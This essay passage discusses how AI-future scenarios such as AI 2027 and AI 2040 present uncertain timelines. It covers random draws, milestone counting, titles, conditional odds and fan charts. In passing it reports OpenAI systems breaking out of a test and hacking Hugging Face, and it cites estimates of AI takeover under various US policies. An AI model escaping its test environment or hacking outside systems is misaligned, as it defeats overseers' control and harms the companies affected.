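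Another way to handle an uncertain date is to set every scenario in the same year and vary everything else. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), describes five ways AI could develop by 2030. Officials had already used an earlier set to test whether their policies would hold up. Because all the scenarios use the same year, 2030 is clearly not a guess about when AGI will arrive. But that year keeps getting closer, and the scenarios go out of date quickly. GO-Science developed its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025, and released *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 to update it.

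### A path drawn at random

An author with a computer model could pick one of its simulated futures at random and narrate it. The author's taste would then not influence the date. Delays and lucky breaks would turn up about as often as the model predicts, whereas a modal path leaves most of them out. No well-known AI scenario seems to have been written this way.

A single draw could be very strange. Under the invented forecast, it has a 30% chance of landing by the end of 2027 and a 26% chance of landing after 2032 or on "never". Readers would have to understand that the year in the story means almost nothing by itself, which is hard to expect when so many took "most likely" to mean "probable". Five draws would give a better impression of the spread, since there is about a 78% chance that at least one falls after 2032 or on "never". But the author would then have to write five stories, and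 will be tempted to redraw any that are dull. Committing publicly to the random numbers before running the model could remove that temptation.

The model would also supply only dates and growth rates, so the writer would still have to decide who wins the elections and whether there is a war. If they chose the most likely outcome every time, the story would be as smooth as before. To avoid this, they would have to choose these outcomes at random too, and explain to readers why the story included a war that was chosen at random.

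### Counting from a milestone

A scenario could also replace calendar dates with the number of months since AI automated coding. AI 2040's account of an unrestrained race would convert easily. In it, AI automates coding in early 2030, a superhuman AI researcher follows in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives in early 2031. These would become month 0, about month 6 and about month 12. Lifland used a similar measure to compare the policies in AI 2040. According to Hamamoto, Lifland estimated that AI would need about a year to get from automated coding to being able to take over if companies race, and about six years under the plan AI 2040 recommends.

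A reader who expects automated coding in 2028 and one who expects it in 2040 could both use a story like this. Newspapers couldn't report that the authors had postponed its events, and it wouldn't be proved wrong if those events hadn't happened by the end of 2027.

However, the length of each step depends on the year in which month 0 falls. Kokotajlo guessed on Lawfare that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast. By that guess, a takeoff that would have taken twelve months would take about four if companies had ten times as many chips when they automated coding. A writer who leaves out the year therefore still has to say how much computing power there is at month 0, and most readers will find that harder to picture than a date. The writer also can't say who is president or how close the next election is, which makes the politics vague.

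People also have to recognise month 0 when it comes. Ord compared AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see that they will pass through it, but the mist thickens so gradually as they climb that they can't agree on when they entered it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people already disagreed about whether Anthropic's Claude Fable was AGI. Automated coding is a narrower milestone, but companies and critics could still disagree for months over whether it had happened, and a warning is of little use to people who can't tell whether month 0 has arrived.

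### Titles and first lines

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, used a much simpler method in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025). The title gives a length of time instead of a calendar year and includes the word "might". In a few sentences before the story starts, he tells readers that it is a nightmare he finds disturbingly plausible, not a prediction, and that he doesn't expect AI to progress so fast.

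The introduction to AI 2027 called that story its authors' "best guess", so a sentence like Clymer's would have changed how the whole piece read. Such a sentence would also not have been quite true of Kokotajlo, who expected something only slightly slower. Readers also can't tell from Clymer's wording how unlikely he thinks the story is. Someone who gives it a 20% chance and someone who gives it a 1% chance could both say they don't expect it.

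Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) has two years in its title, which readers will naturally take as the start and end of the story. This leaves headline writers no single year to turn into a prophecy, but the title doesn't show when Laine expects the important events. Other authors have followed AI 2027 in putting a single year in the title. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he was pleased to see "Europe 2031", a scenario by other people that his own had clearly inspired.

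### The recommended path in AI 2040

The group kept a year in the title of AI 2040 but changed its meaning, as the launch post describes the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 American presidential election. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal to China, the two countries inspect each other's data centres, and developers stop training new models for a time. Research restarts in 2030 in full public view, pauses again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and moves on to superintelligence in 2040.

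Alexander helped write it, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) he called it a "wish list". The United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally would. The authors don't expect this to happen, and they published the odds they gave to each course the United States might take. Hamamoto reports these figures from a supplement on their website:

| Plan | What the United States does | Authors' odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover if it does |
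|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a slowdown with China that each side can verify, and opens AI research to public view | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and uses the extra time for safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by at least two months through regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to slow down by at least a month | 10–20% | 40% |
| D | Lets companies race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

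(The odds are the lowest and highest given by five authors. The last column has Lifland's own estimates, for plans that begin in early 2029. The authors count Plan S, an indefinite halt, under "other".)

All five thought Plan D the most likely, and Larsen gave it a 50% chance. The odds vary with the source and the date. Rodriguez and Cox give Plan A "or something like it" a 5–20% chance. On Lawfare, the host said Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20% after OpenAI's systems broke out of a test in July and hacked the company Hugging Face. In every version, though, the authors think their own story will probably not come true. Readers of AI 2027 had to work that out from a footnote about medians.

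The odds have also been misunderstood. In the first version of his guide, Hamamoto gave "about 42%" as the team's estimate of its chance of success, which he later corrected. The figure is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the United States attempts Plan A. The chance of that attempt is the 3–15% in the table, so the chance of both is roughly 1% to 6%. Anyone who quotes a probability from a conditional story has to include the condition, which readers can miss as easily as a footnote.

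The year 2040 is not a firm part of the recommendation, either. In the scenario, humans hand over authority that year, and Alexander wrote that the intelligence explosion comes soon afterwards "just for narrative flow". He thought that if the AIs of the time said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them until then. Rodriguez and Cox likewise report that the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor describes the authors as guessing that the handover to AI will happen in 2040. That is fair for a world that follows the plan, but a reader who missed that condition would take it for an ordinary forecast.

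Recommendation and prediction are harder to separate within the story than the label suggests. Hamamoto explains that the authors recommend carrying out the plan and predict the effects it would have. The economy's growth of about 50% in 2032 is therefore a prediction, and James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute fairly criticised it as one when he doubted that any realistic scenario included such a year. The default date of 2030 is also a forecast and has all the difficulties that AI 2027's date had.

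Some details in the story are neither forecasts nor advice. Nothing important happens until the deal with China, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret this. He thought domestic regulation would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. A policymaker looking for recommendations in the story could reasonably have assumed that the order of events was one of them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz listed people's objections to the scenario, including that it "conflates realistic prediction with aspiration".

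The order of events matters most for the deal, which comes in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have taken over its own development. The deal comes soon enough if Larsen's median is about right. In July 2026, however, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the deal. By November, the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so a president who followed the story's calendar would probably have been about two years late. A reader of Astral Codex Ten had worried about the opposite error, asking how the plan would adapt if AI progressed more slowly than expected.

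The label therefore solves only part of the problem. Nobody who reads the first page should think the authors predict superintelligence in 2040, but they still had to pick a date for the danger, and a date that is too late does more harm in a plan than in a forecast. If AI 2040 is too late, the people who trust it most will think they have until 2029 to act, whereas a date that was too early in AI 2027 would have led some readers to prepare sooner than they needed to.

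Careful qualification also adds length. The scenario is 90 pages long and has more than a dozen supplements, and the authors at first declined to summarise it because they thought a summary wouldn't do it justice. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, by a reader who preferred the scenario to AI 2027, argued that many people who should read the scenario won't because of its length. The group added a one-page summary for policymakers in September.

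### Showing the whole range

Ord recommended that people stop summarising forecasts as single dates. He argued that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and that most of them have broad forecasts anyway. His median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% range ran from three to a hundred years away. He imagined a policymaker studying Kokotajlo's graph and concluding that Kokotajlo had no idea when AI would arrive, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thought this conclusion understated what the graph showed but was still a much better summary than "four years".

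He also divided Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. This is one of the clearest presentations of an AI forecast, because it has no single date for a journalist to quote and it uses periods that matter to the people who have to act. Readers can see that the next term is the most likely, but that the other periods together are nearly twice as likely.

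One of Ord's readers doubted that explaining a distribution would work in conversation, because with most friends it would take "an hour and a large napkin", and vaguer answers seemed to strike people as unhelpful. Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That gives two dates and a rough probability for each in one sentence. The AI 2040 website similarly says that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years.

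A wide range also lets people choose the part they like. Ord expected government ministers to do this. He compared them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider it credible that it won't. A story about an early eruption is harder to ignore, which is a reason to publish the range with a story rather than alone.

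In 1996 the Bank of England began showing its inflation forecast as a fan chart, with shaded bands that widen into the future. It centred the bands on the mode, the single most likely outcome, so the median was higher than the centre when the Bank thought inflation was more likely to overshoot than undershoot. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and concluded that the charts conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly and got little attention from the public. He advised the Bank to drop them and publish alternative scenarios next to its central forecast. The Bank has since made more use of scenarios. In May 2025 it published one with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation. Readers could compare both with the central forecast in the same report, which a dated AI story on its own doesn't allow.

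An AI scenario could compare its timeline with its authors' own forecasts. AI 2040's website does this in part. It says that Kokotajlo expects things to go somewhat faster than in the story. It also gives the authors' median dates for AGI from when they finished AI 2027, including a range of 2031 to 2035 for Kokotajlo's co-authors, which the foreword to AI 2027 left out.

AI 2027 also had a panel of statistics that changed as readers scrolled through the months. The authors could have added the chance that AI would have got that far by the month shown. Under the invented forecast, the panel would show 10% at the end of 2026 and 30% at the end of 2027. The authors' real forecasts differed, so the panel would have needed to show a range. Readers would have seen the number as they reached the story's most dramatic events, but people who only heard the title would not have seen it.
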